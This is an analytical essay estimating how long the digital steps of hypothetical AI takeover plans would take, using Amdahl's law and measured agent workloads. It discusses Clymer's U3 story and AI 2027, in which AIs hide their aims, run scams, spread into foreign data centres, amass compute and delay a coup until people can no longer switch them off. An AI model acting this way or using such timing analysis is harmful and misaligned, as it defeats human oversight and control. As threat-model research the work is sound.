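# How long the purely digital steps of a hypothetical AI takeover plan would take

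## Why faster thinking does not shorten every digital step

An AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how an AI system, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, might seize power. Steps that need only computers and networks can still include hours in which the AI has nothing to do but wait, though such scenarios often treat these steps as nearly instant because an AI can think many times faster than a person.

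A given training run, for example, takes just as long even if the AI agent that started it thinks a hundred times faster. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents (language models that act through software tools) 32 graphics processors, or GPUs, and 104 hours to improve a small language model. Within the first hour, each agent had put together several hundred thousand training examples. Each then started a fine-tuning run, which adapts an existing model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These first full runs took 4.4 to 8.5 hours, while a typical turn of the agents' own work lasted 4 seconds. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent edit the code, submit a single training job and stop until the job had finished. The median run took about 2.5 hours and the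 longest about six days.

A *digital step* is a step of a plan that the planner carries out entirely through computers and networks, with no physical work. Its *wall-clock time* is how long the step takes by an outside clock. Part of this is *thinking time*, which the AI spends reasoning and writing, and which shrinks when the AI runs faster. The rest is *waiting time*, which stays the same however fast the AI thinks. The fine-tuning run above counts as waiting time, even though the agent chose to run it and the GPUs were busy throughout.

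### Four kinds of wait

Training a model, compiling a large program, running its tests and scoring a new model all belong to the first kind, waits for computation. One full evaluation in the *Athanor* experiment took 26 minutes. The processors do the same arithmetic at the same rate however fast the agent thinks.

Signals also need time to travel. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply from a server 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second. *API de inferencia IA más rápida en 2026* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a hosting company's blog, reports a month of measured network delays to AI services from three places. The delays ranged from 19 milliseconds for the quickest service from Tokyo to 257 milliseconds for OpenAI's from São Paulo. Distance explains only part of that range, because delays from a single city differed several-fold between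 companies. A delay of 257 milliseconds is trivial for one request, but over ten thousand requests in a row, each needing the previous reply, it would add up to about 43 minutes.

Some waits come from a service's own rules. A company may cap how many requests an account can make in a given time (a rate limit) or how many customers it admits. Access to faster AI models can be limited in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a much faster way of running one of its models, open at first only to a select group of customers (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). OpenAI says on the sign-up page that capacity is limited and that it will choose among applicants based on workload and availability (*Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*).

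The last kind is an action by another person or organisation, called a *counterparty*. For example, a maintainer has to approve a change to a shared program, a seller has to accept an order, or an employer has to answer an application. A counterparty can take anywhere from seconds to months to respond, and may never respond at all.

Separating the four kinds of delay matters because different changes shorten each one. More or better hardware can shorten a computation, and a nearer server can shorten a signal's path. A service can relax its limits and a counterparty can respond sooner, but none of these delays gets shorter just because the AI finishes its own part sooner.

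### How fast a model can think

Thinking is computation too, so it takes time. A language model normally writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that no useful piece of a model's work fits into one tick of a GPU's clock. People sometimes estimate that AI thinks millions of times faster than the brain because a GPU ticks about a billion times a second, while a synapse fires 1 to 100 times, but this comparison ignores how many ticks each step of the model's work takes. The basic operation is a matrix multiplication, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model needs around 200 of them in sequence for each token, so it takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token, or a second to produce 50. A GPU can serve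 many users during those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make any single user's text arrive sooner.

Newer hardware has exceeded the figure of 50, though not by millions. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026, the ten highest-ranked entries generated between 56 and 139 tokens a second. The fastest model, Celeris-1, reached 1,581, but it has no score in the site's intelligence ranking. Hard thinking also uses a lot of tokens. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten minutes to begin answering the site's test prompt, compared with 11 seconds at its lowest.

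OpenAI's Ultrafast mode produces up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard rate for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Cerebras (2026), which makes the chips, the usual bottleneck is memory, because ordinary GPUs must repeatedly move the model's weights from separate memory chips to the processor. Splitting the model over more GPUs helps only up to a point, since the chips must synchronise after every layer. Cerebras instead builds a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights beside the cores. Faster output is also more expensive. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price for a nominal 2.5-fold speed-up, which later fell to about 1.75-fold.

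In a reply to the clock-speed essay, one reader calculated that circuits dedicated to a single model might run about a million times faster than the brain, using a few thousand times the hardware that a leading model then occupied. Someone then pointed out that signals would need time to cross so large a machine. Nobody in that exchange had built one, and a scenario that assumes such a speed should at least include the time needed to build the hardware, which is not a digital step.

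Running more copies of a model may do little to speed up a task in which each step depends on earlier ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. Extra processors finish the easy puzzles sooner because each blank can be filled without knowing the others. In the hard puzzle, each blank depends on the rest, so the solver has to go step by step. The paper also proves that diffusion models, which refine a whole output over repeated passes, have the same limitation if the underlying network has a fixed depth. The argument rests on a widely held but unproved assumption. It also concerns the general case, so a good parallel method may still handle most instances that come up in practice.

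### Amdahl's law and the ceiling

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is used to calculate how much time a speed-up saves. Amdahl's 1967 paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, is about machines with many processors, but the arithmetic applies to any job in which only one part gets faster.

Take a step that lasts a time T at some stated baseline speed of thinking. Call p the share of T spent thinking, so that thinking takes pT and waiting takes (1 − p)T. Now let the AI think k times faster than the baseline. Thinking falls to pT/k and waiting stays where it was. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall gain S:

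S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows without limit, p/k approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). This value is the *ceiling*, the most that faster thinking could speed up this step.

Suppose a step takes 10 hours, of which 6 are thinking and 4 are waiting. The fraction spent thinking, p, is 0.6, so faster thinking can speed up the step by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

| Speed-up k | Thinking | Waiting | Whole step | Gain S |
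|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 36 minutes | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.17 |
| 100 | 3.6 minutes | 4 hours | 4.06 hours | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 22 seconds | 4 hours | 4.006 hours | 2.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the first factor of ten. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves a little over three minutes.

The possible speed-up depends heavily on the baseline, which scenario writers do not always state. If the 6 hours of thinking are a human engineer's, faster thinking can make the whole task at most 2.5 times faster. If the baseline is an AI that already thinks 100 times faster than the engineer, thinking takes up only 1.5% of the 4.06 hours, and speeding it up further can gain no more than about 1.5%. The share of time that today's agents spend thinking therefore cannot be used in a calculation where k is relative to people.

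Ultrafast mode is advertised as up to 14 times faster than the standard version, but the measured speedups on whole tasks are much smaller. Cerebras found that it finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times sooner, and difficult exam questions, where the model's own generation takes up most of the time, 6.9 times sooner. If the model really ran 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law would put thinking at about 88% of the standard version's time on the professional tasks. Speeding up the thinking alone could then make those tasks at most about 8.7 times faster. This is only an estimate, since the model's true speed may be below the advertised maximum, which would account for part of the shortfall.

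*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) includes timings of a tool-using system called Toolformer on two machines. Here too, the language model's share of the total time fell, from about 88% to 77% on the machine with the better GPU.

Some research loops are nearly all thinking and don't wait on long training runs, so faster thinking can shorten them a lot. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), one AI agent repeatedly rewrote a program that prompted other models for game-playing strategies and then tested them in simulations of 15 to 30 seconds. Thinking, including both the agent's own work and the other models' generation, took between 92% and 98% of the 62 hours. That puts the maximum speedup from faster thinking between about 12 and 57 times.

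The law as written covers one step, or several in a row. A whole plan takes as long as its *critical path*, the chain of steps that must follow one another and together take the most time. A wait outside that chain delays the plan only if it grows long enough to become part of the longest chain.

### Waits that can change

A purely digital plan needs no factories, shipping or laboratory work, so it avoids many of the longest delays, but the waiting described above remains. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines an AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, yet he still puts the "speed of the outside world" first among the things that would hold it back. His examples include living cells and hardware, but also communication with people and even existing software. A purely digital plan would avoid the delays from cells but not those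 from people or software.

Amodei also rejects the opposite extreme and expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. In a forum reply to Amodei, one reader went further and asked how anyone could be confident that nothing could speed up or circumvent such bottlenecks, given far more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on them. The *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* takes a similar view of AI research. It lists model retraining and costly experiments as possible bottlenecks, but calls neither decisive.

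This objection is a serious one, but it is more about cleverness than speed. In Amdahl's law, the waiting times are fixed. An AI that plans better may change them, and today's agents already do so in small ways.

Better scheduling can shorten the wait for computing jobs. In *ComputeWise* (2026), a test of how research agents use GPUs, Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the same 16 training jobs in separate attempts. One attempt took 1.06 times as long as a reference schedule and another took 2.26 times as long. Better scheduling alone could therefore halve the time, though the jobs still had to run. The test kept only tasks on which agents tended to waste GPU time, so the gap doesn't show how common such waste is.

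Agents can also overlap waits. The agents that Zhou and colleagues studied kept several training jobs going at once, so two five-hour runs could take five hours instead of ten. This works only when neither run needs the other's result. *SPORK* (2026) proposes overlapping waits with thinking for agents that call outside tools, but this saves less time as k rises. In the 10-hour example at k = 100, the thinking takes only 3.6 minutes, so a perfect overlap would save 3.6 minutes.

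AI agents can sometimes avoid a wait. The *Athanor* agents first did reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward), which typically took 1.6 hours each. They then raised their best development score from 61.7 to 65.5, largely by averaging the weights of models they had already trained, which takes no new training run. They still had to wait for an evaluation to find out whether a new average was better.

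## Splitting a scenario's digital steps into thinking and waiting

Writers of takeover scenarios usually give times such as "within weeks" or "after a few months". An analyst can't apply Amdahl's law to a period like this without first estimating how much of it is thinking and how much is waiting. The procedure has five parts:

1. List the steps, with a start and an end for each, and note which earlier steps each one depends on.
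2. For each step, ask what would remain if thinking took no time. Suppose every decision, message and line of code is ready the moment the AI needs it, and write down what still has to happen before the next step can begin.
3. Name the kind of wait: computation, signal travel, a service's limits or a counterparty. Note also whether the AI has to wait or prefers to.
4. Attach a range of durations from a source about a comparable task. If there is no such source, leave the range blank.
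5. Mark which waits can run at the same time as other steps.

Suppose a scenario has an AI adapt a small model "in a day". Even if the AI thought instantly, it would still have to wait for one training run and one evaluation, which would take roughly 5 to 9 hours going by the times in the *Athanor* experiment. The other 15 to 19 hours are thinking or unexplained. If the AI has to see the first result before it can choose a second run, the wait doubles to between 10 and 18 hours. These figures are for a small model, and training a leading model from scratch would take far longer.

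The measured length of a step can depend most on where the measurement starts and ends. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal a leading American AI model. The active part of the theft takes under two hours, but the forecasters also assume the spies had been inside the company for years.

### Clymer's two-year scenario

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* is a short story about U3, an AI that hides its aims from the company that built it. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story neither a prediction nor pure fantasy. He gives durations for four of its largely digital steps.

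| Step | Time given | What could remain if thinking took no time | Clymer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3 goes from 10 to 20 times the speed of human experts | Within a few weeks | Training and testing the new design | U3 finds a better architecture |
| U3 goes from 20 to 100 times | A few weeks later | Producing training data, training, testing | U3 trains itself on its own weaknesses |
| U3 runs in the data centres of Israel, China and Russia | Within months | Officials testing the system and coming to trust it | U3 is patient and builds trust |
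| U3 gathers computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU | After a few months | Waiting for pay, finding sellers, getting the hardware running | U3 reinvests everything it earns |

Clymer describes what U3 does for the two speed gains, but not how long any part of it takes. Three weeks at 20 times human speed is more than a year of an expert's work, and the company has the equivalent of a thousand top researchers running at once. U3 could therefore spend those weeks doing a great deal of thinking, or doing a little thinking and mostly waiting for training runs.

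The split between thinking and waiting affects how much faster the next gain comes. Suppose the first gain takes three weeks. If all of that is thinking, an equally hard problem takes about ten days at double the thinking speed. If two of the three weeks are training and testing, it takes two and a half weeks. Clymer writes that U3 finds further improvements "even more quickly" after the first gain, yet the next one also takes a few weeks. That gain is much larger, which could explain the time it takes, so a reader can't tell from the story whether training is holding U3 back.

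The spread into national data centres is easier to judge. Copying a model takes little time, as the two hours in *AI 2027* suggest, so nearly all of the "months" must be spent waiting for people. Some of that wait is unavoidable because officials decide when to give a new system more access, but some may come from U3's own caution. Clymer calls both patience, and an analyst has no basis for separating them.

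The compute step has the least support. "A few months" may be right, but the story gives no way to check it. U3 earns money from remote jobs, financial trades and scams, but Clymer doesn't say how much it earns, what the GPUs cost or how long they take to arrive. It also isn't clear whether U3 rents or buys the hardware.

The dates don't help either. U3 turns against its makers in March 2026 and only then spreads and gathers compute, yet Clymer has it controlling its scattered GPUs by "early 2026". It is safer to use the stated durations and ignore the dates.

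Clymer expects readers to object that "the experiments would take too long", and asks them to remember the difference between a blogger writing on a Sunday afternoon and an AI with a nation's worth of GPUs. Like the objection to Amodei, this reply is about cleverness rather than speed. It also comes close to relying on a "superintelligence of the gaps", an AI that wins by unexplained means, which Clymer admits elsewhere in the story is unsatisfying.

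Later in the story, U3 can't do science as fast as it can think because many laboratory experiments take days. Clymer calls these delays its biggest bottleneck. U3 replaces some experiments with simulations, so it waits on computation instead, which more GPUs can speed up. The main laboratory work still takes about four months.

### Thinking speed and research pace in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. *AI 2027* equates them to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster. Yet OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (finding better ways to turn computing power into capable AI) is only 4 times faster than it would be without AI. *AI 2027* attributes the gap to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns from extra coding.

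The figure of 30 measures how fast the AI finishes work, which isn't quite the same as how fast it thinks. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, define it to mean that a coding task takes the AI 30 times less time, whether or not it thinks 30 times faster. Clymer measures U3's speed in the same way. However, a chart in the scenario compares the figure with human thought at 10 words a second, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect each copy to produce about 400 tokens a second, which OpenAI's Ultrafast mode already exceeds.

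A speed defined this way already includes the waits inside each task, so it can't serve as k in Amdahl's law. Suppose 2% of a human coder's time on a task goes to builds and tests that faster thinking can't shorten. To finish the task 30 times sooner, the AI has to think about 73 times faster than the coder. If such waits take up a thirtieth of the time or more, no thinking speed is enough, and the AI has to shorten the waits.

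Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why research speeds up less than coding by describing a research team's work. The team thinks of an experiment, writes the code, runs it, discusses the result and chooses what to do next. They suppose that Agent-3's combined speed and numbers make writing code about 100 times faster. But the experiments still have to run, and human scientists still make most of the choices at this stage.

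If nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a gain of 4 only if coding had taken up about 76% of the original loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't estimate that share. They ask instead how plentiful coding could get more out of the same GPUs, and multiply their guesses:

| Change | Effect on research pace |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project most of the GPUs for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
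| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less, through fewer bugs and earlier stopping | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots shared by copies of one model | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first change becomes worthwhile because a team that codes almost instantly no longer leaves its GPUs idle between experiments. Together the guesses give a gain of 5.8 (range 3.4 to 10), rounded to 5, which is close to the scenario's 4. On this account, most of the gain comes from using the waiting time better, so the 4 isn't an upper limit of the kind Amdahl's law gives.

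They also make a second estimate, for a later stage at which AI does all the research. If every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same GPUs, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut their productivity in each of those hours to 22% of its present level, so research would speed up by a factor of about 7. They base the 22% on a guess that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their present pace. Six AI safety researchers, polled informally, had given a median of 60%, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered because leading companies' work depends more on compute. With the original 60% and a simple power-law extrapolation, research would speed up by a factor of about 14, twice as much.

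Later in 2027 the gap between thinking speed and research progress seems to close. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress reaches 10 times the human pace in June and about 50 times in September, when 300,000 copies of the next model, Agent-4, think about 50 times faster than people. Agent-4 still has to wait, because the forecasters write that a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back heavily. It keeps up because it chooses experiments better than any human and has taken over decisions that people used to make, so time spent waiting for a human scientist in March is now part of the AI's own thinking.

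A forum post called *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticised these later figures. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, by the same author, withdrew part of the criticism. The author had expected tasks outside an AI researcher's job to slow progress after each milestone, but the forecasters' milestones turned out to cover those tasks too, so no slow human tasks would remain once an AI reached one. The author thought that reaching the milestones might then take longer. One reply to the original post argued that any remaining objection has to assume that compute is short and that there is no way around the shortage. The same commenter thought that better choices and flawless code could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times more useful. The scenario's later speeds depend on a gain like this, which nobody has measured.

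There is a smaller gap of this kind at real companies. When Anthropic described its Mythos model, it estimated that AI's overall gain to its research and development was well below 2x. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the company's researchers could still be more than twice as productive, because research needs compute as well as labour. METR's analyst guesses that the overall gain will reach 2x when the researchers' productivity gain is about 3.5x.

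The forecasters have since changed their model to account for more waiting. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it benefits from better software, which somewhat slowed the predicted progress from automated coding to far more capable AI. One forecaster also made that progress take at least six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

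### Forced and chosen waits

In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the company keeps racing and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) arrives in December 2027. The takeover comes about two and a half years later, in mid-2030. The AIs live through a century of subjective time in the first half of 2028 alone, about 200 times human speed, so slow thinking can't explain the delay.

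A wait is *forced* if the next step can't happen without it, as when an AI needs a trained model that doesn't exist yet. It is *chosen* if the AI could go ahead but expects to do better by waiting. In the scenario, the AI could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence first. Its successor "waits unusually long" to make success more certain.

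Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, defended the two-and-a-half-year delay in August 2026 on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said the AI loses little by waiting, because the main danger is that people take back control, and by then it considers this extremely unlikely. It also wants to be very sure that its industrial base is self-sufficient, so it can survive without human workers. Lifland added that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing and didn't feel strongly about it. The delay is therefore weak evidence about how long a real AI would wait.

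The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a slower process must determine the date, perhaps the time needed to build things, and Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic. In the scenario, people and then robots build factories through 2028 and 2029. The AI chooses to wait for the factories, but after that choice it can't avoid the construction time. Because that time is physical, it shouldn't count toward the length of a digital step.

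The build-up could also take much longer than the scenario allows. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, compares it with the American switch to war production in the 1940s. Ford took three years from the government's request to reach a rate of one bomber an hour. Alexander is sceptical of the scenario's assumption that a superintelligence could manage a similar change in one year.

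Clymer's U3 is just as patient at first, but rival AIs improve every day, and it later hurries to act before they can stop it. In *AI 2027*, the only serious rival, a Chinese AI, makes a deal instead. Unlike a forced wait, a chosen one can thus shrink to nothing when circumstances change. An analyst should set chosen waits to zero to find the shortest time a plan could take, but keep them and record what might shorten them when estimating how long it would probably take.

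### Common errors

Thinking takes time and compute, and ignoring them is a common error. At 50 times human speed, a problem that needs ten years of one expert's reasoning still takes about ten weeks. More copies of the AI shorten this only if they can divide the problem among them. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 25% for their experiments. A U3 confined to its own 10,000 H100s would have to divide a far smaller supply between thinking and experiments.

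Adding waits together overstates the total when they overlap. Clymer gives "within months" for the spread to three countries and "a few months" for gathering compute. U3 reaches the internet through Russia, so it can start earning money before it spreads to the other two countries. If reaching Russia takes one month and gathering compute takes three, the whole sequence could last four months rather than the half year that adding both waits might suggest. The spread to the other two countries would happen while U3 gathers compute.

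Counting time the AI chooses to wait as unavoidable delay makes a plan look slower than it has to be. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence, and another thirty pass before the takeover. An analyst who counted all thirty as waiting time would conclude that the speed of outside events determines the length of at least three-quarters of the plan. Most of that time would come from the AI's choice to wait, which it could reverse, and from factories it could decide not to wait for.

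Finally, a step can look digital even though a person has to act. If someone only has to answer a message or approve a purchase online, the step is still digital, but it includes a wait for a counterparty. If someone has to carry a device or install a server for the AI, the step includes physical work and needs a separate estimate. U3 depends on a human informant to spread, and someone has to plug in any GPUs it buys. Research inside a data centre can also depend on people. In June 2027, OpenBrain's human researchers no longer write code, but its progress would still slow by half without them.

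## Waits inside a working session: builds, tests and network calls

In a takeover scenario, an AI agent would carry out many of the digital steps, such as changing a program or gathering information, by working in a loop at a computer. The agent reads the task and everything that has happened so far, reasons about what to do next and writes a command. A program called the *harness* runs the command and adds the result to the text the agent reads, and then the agent reasons again. The agent usually has nothing to do until the result arrives.

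Each command is a *tool call*, whether it opens a file, runs a program or fetches a web page. An agent can issue several calls in one turn, in which case it waits for the slowest. *TomasuLLM* (2026) therefore gives the length of the loop as roughly:

loop time = the sum, over all turns, of (model time + the longest tool call in that turn)

Suppose an agent reasons for 5 seconds, requests three web pages at the same time that take 1, 2 and 9 seconds to load, and then reasons for another 5 seconds. The loop takes 19 seconds. If the agent reasoned a hundred times faster, the loop would still take 9.1 seconds. Speeding up the two quicker pages wouldn't shorten the loop, because the agent waits for the slowest one.

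Most tool calls by coding agents are short. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds. Only 4% of calls lasted longer than a minute, but they took up 85% of the time spent on tools. To estimate tool time, an analyst can therefore focus on the few commands that run for minutes.

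### Start-up, builds and tests

An agent usually works in a *container*, an isolated environment that holds a program and the other software it needs. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed Claude Code on software-engineering tasks, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash running on a local GPU. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of the total time. Most of that time was spent remapping the ownership of the files inside the container. The figure doesn't include downloading the containers, which were 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes.

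An agent waits for start-up once per container. The tasks took 6 to 11 minutes on average, so start-up was a large part of them, but the same delay would hardly matter in an all-day session.

Tests took the largest share of command-line time after that, 73% with Haiku and 45% with GLM, while installing packages took about 10%. The average command finished in 4 to 6 seconds, but in 85% of Haiku's tasks and 97% of GLM's, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row.

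A full check of a project takes longer. Many software teams use *continuous integration*, in which a server rebuilds the program and runs its tests after each change. *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (2026) reports a median build time of 11 minutes for one group of 77 projects. Build times vary a lot within a project. In three-quarters of the projects, the longest 18% of builds took at least 55% of the total build time. A full build of a very large program, such as a web browser, can take hours on one machine.

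These differences add up when each change depends on the last result. Suppose an agent has to change a program and check it 50 times, one after another. However fast it thinks, it will wait a total of about 4 minutes if each check takes 5 seconds, 9 hours if each takes 11 minutes, and two days if each takes an hour. To estimate how long such a step would take, an analyst needs to know which program the agent is changing and roughly how many attempts it will need.

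### How much of a session is waiting

Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning took 40–45% of total task time. By Amdahl's law, instant reasoning would make such tasks only 1.7 to 1.8 times faster.

Other measurements allow a much larger speed-up. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on two H100 GPUs. On five benchmarks covering data analysis, general research questions, software engineering and command-line work, the models took 71–98% of the time. The maximum speed-up from faster models alone is therefore between 3.4 and 50 times.

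Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, tested three harnesses with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks five times each. Tools took 13–48% of the time, and the harness took up to 9%. A faster model alone could therefore speed up the work by a factor of at most 2.1 where tools took the largest share of the time, and at most 7.7 where they took the smallest.

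*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten applications, including coding agents, research assistants and agents that operate a desktop. In five of them, work outside the language model took at least as long as the model did.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count container start-up. Without it, tools take 20% of the remaining time with Haiku and 35% with GLM in Zheng and colleagues' measurements, and the ceiling on speedup rises from below 2 to about 5.1 for Haiku and 2.9 for GLM. The higher figures suit a long session better, because the agent starts its container only once.

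Yuan and colleagues count a call to another AI agent as a tool call, even though the second agent spends much of that time thinking. On GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, such calls averaged 5 to 15 minutes, depending on the model. GAIA also had the largest share of tool time, so the ceiling of 3.4 is probably too low.

In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, tools took 60% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's final answer. For Codex, about 19% of the measured tool time was not spent running the command itself, and the researchers suspect that some of it was spent waiting for a person to approve commands. An AI that needs no approval would avoid any such wait.

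The share of time spent waiting also depends on the type of task. In *JS²* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model took 99.87% of the time on short programming exercises, where the finished code runs almost instantly, but only 60–72% on three sets of web-search questions. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 3 Flash, found even more waiting in web search. Web services took 49% of the time and local processing of the pages another 10.5%, leaving about 40% for the model. In the same paper's coding tasks, local commands took 39% of the time.

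Everyday work seems to involve more waiting than benchmarks do, and faster models explain only part of the difference. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, models typically generated 34 to 47 tokens a second, counting the delay before the first one. The Qwen model that Yuan and colleagues used generated about 30 to 34 when its GPUs had enough memory. The everyday models were therefore up to about 1.6 times faster, which would raise the highest benchmark tool share from 29% to about 39%, still well below the everyday figure of 60%. Benchmark tasks also tend to be short and self-contained, while real projects include commands that run for minutes or even hours. The everyday figure is probably the better guide to a long digital step, though the developers were mostly building and testing computer systems for research, which may involve unusually long commands.

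The widest gap is between two measurements of agents that operate a desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) found that taking screenshots and carrying out actions used only 1–3% of the time. Chang and colleagues tested a desktop agent on tasks from the same benchmark and found that the simulated desktop used more than 70%. For model speed alone to explain this, the second agent's model would have to be roughly 70 to 220 times faster. The agents' designs probably explain part of the gap. Abhyankar and colleagues tested agents that used older models and called them several times for each action, to plan it and then to judge the plans or review the result. The two teams may also have counted different things as desktop time. Neither figure necessarily applies to desktop agents in general.

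### When agents share a computer

Amdahl's law treats waits as fixed, but they may not be when many agents share a computer. Choi and colleagues recorded agents' work and replayed it with a new task arriving every two seconds. They reran the commands but made the model's responses take one, two or three times as long as in the recording.

Tripling the model's response time made coding tasks take 2.59 times as long with eight processor cores, but only 1.5 times as long with two. If response time is a share p of the original total, tripling it adds 2p times that total. The tasks therefore behaved as if response time made up 80% of the total with eight cores and 25% with two. At those shares, faster responses alone could speed up the tasks by a factor of at most about 4.9 with eight cores and 1.3 with two.

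The agents with two cores spent more of their time waiting because their commands were competing for the processor. Faster responses made the commands pile up. With two cores, the commands reached their processor limit in 78% of the measured intervals at the fastest response speed, compared with 41% at the slowest. Faster thinking can therefore make the waits longer. A scenario with thousands of AI copies should also include the number of computers available to run their commands, because the GPUs that generate text don't run the tests.

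### What happens as models get faster

As thinking gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time. If thinking takes a share p of the time today and becomes k times faster, while the waits stay the same length, waiting will take a share (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p/k) of the new total. The table applies this formula to the measurements above, with k measured relative to the models in each study rather than to people.

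| Measurement | Thinking today | Ceiling | Waiting at k = 10 | Waiting at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, with start-up | 40–45% | 1.7–1.8 | 92–94% | 99% |
| Zheng and colleagues, without start-up | 65–80% | 2.9–5.1 | 71–84% | 96–98% |
| Yuan and colleagues, five benchmarks | 71–98% | 3.4–50 | 17–80% | 67–98% |
| Park and colleagues, ignoring harness time | 52–87% | 2.1–7.7 | 60–90% | 94–99% |
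| Zhu and colleagues, everyday coding | about 40% | 1.7 | 94% | 99% |
| Choi and colleagues, web search | about 40% | 1.7 | 94% | 99% |
| Wen and colleagues, web search | 60–72% | 2.5–3.5 | 80–87% | 98% |

The share of time spent waiting varies widely across measurements of today's agents, but much less for agents that think 100 times faster. At that speed, waiting takes up at least two-thirds of the time in every row of the table and over 90% in most. An analyst can therefore often estimate how long a very fast AI would take by adding up the waits and ignoring the thinking time. The main exception is work that is almost all reasoning, such as the short programming exercises, where the ceiling on the speedup from faster thinking is above 700.

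OpenAI ran into this problem when it prepared a model that generated nearly 1,000 tokens a second, up from about 65 for earlier ones, as Yu and Nathan (2026) describe in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*. After every tool call, OpenAI's servers processed the whole conversation again before the model could continue. This delay had been easy to miss with slower models, but now users had to wait for the servers' ordinary processors before they could use the fast chips.

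Engineers shortened the delay by keeping a connection open and storing the conversation in memory. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, these and other changes cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and the servers by 80%. Whole tasks with 20 or more tool calls became up to about 40% faster, according to OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode*.

The faster model made a delay noticeable that didn't depend on the model's speed. People then removed much of that delay by redesigning the service, which included a two-month effort to build the new connection. An AI might do such work sooner, but only on systems it can change, which wouldn't include a website it only visits.

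### Network delay

Some network delay would remain even with perfect software. London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart. At the speed of light in fibre, a message and its reply take at least 170 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables don't follow the shortest route. If an AI needs 10,000 such exchanges and each depends on the last, the signals alone take about 28 minutes.

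The AI can avoid most of this delay by running its software closer to the server. At a distance of 100 kilometres, the same 10,000 exchanges need only 10 seconds of travel time. The AI can also request many items in one message when it knows in advance what it needs. Network distance rarely adds more than minutes to a plan, unless the plan requires a very large number of small exchanges with a computer that the AI can't run software near.

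Slow websites are a bigger problem. *SPORK* includes timings from BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that agents answer by searching and reading the web. The median tool call took 1.19 seconds, about seven times the minimum delay between London and Sydney. The slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

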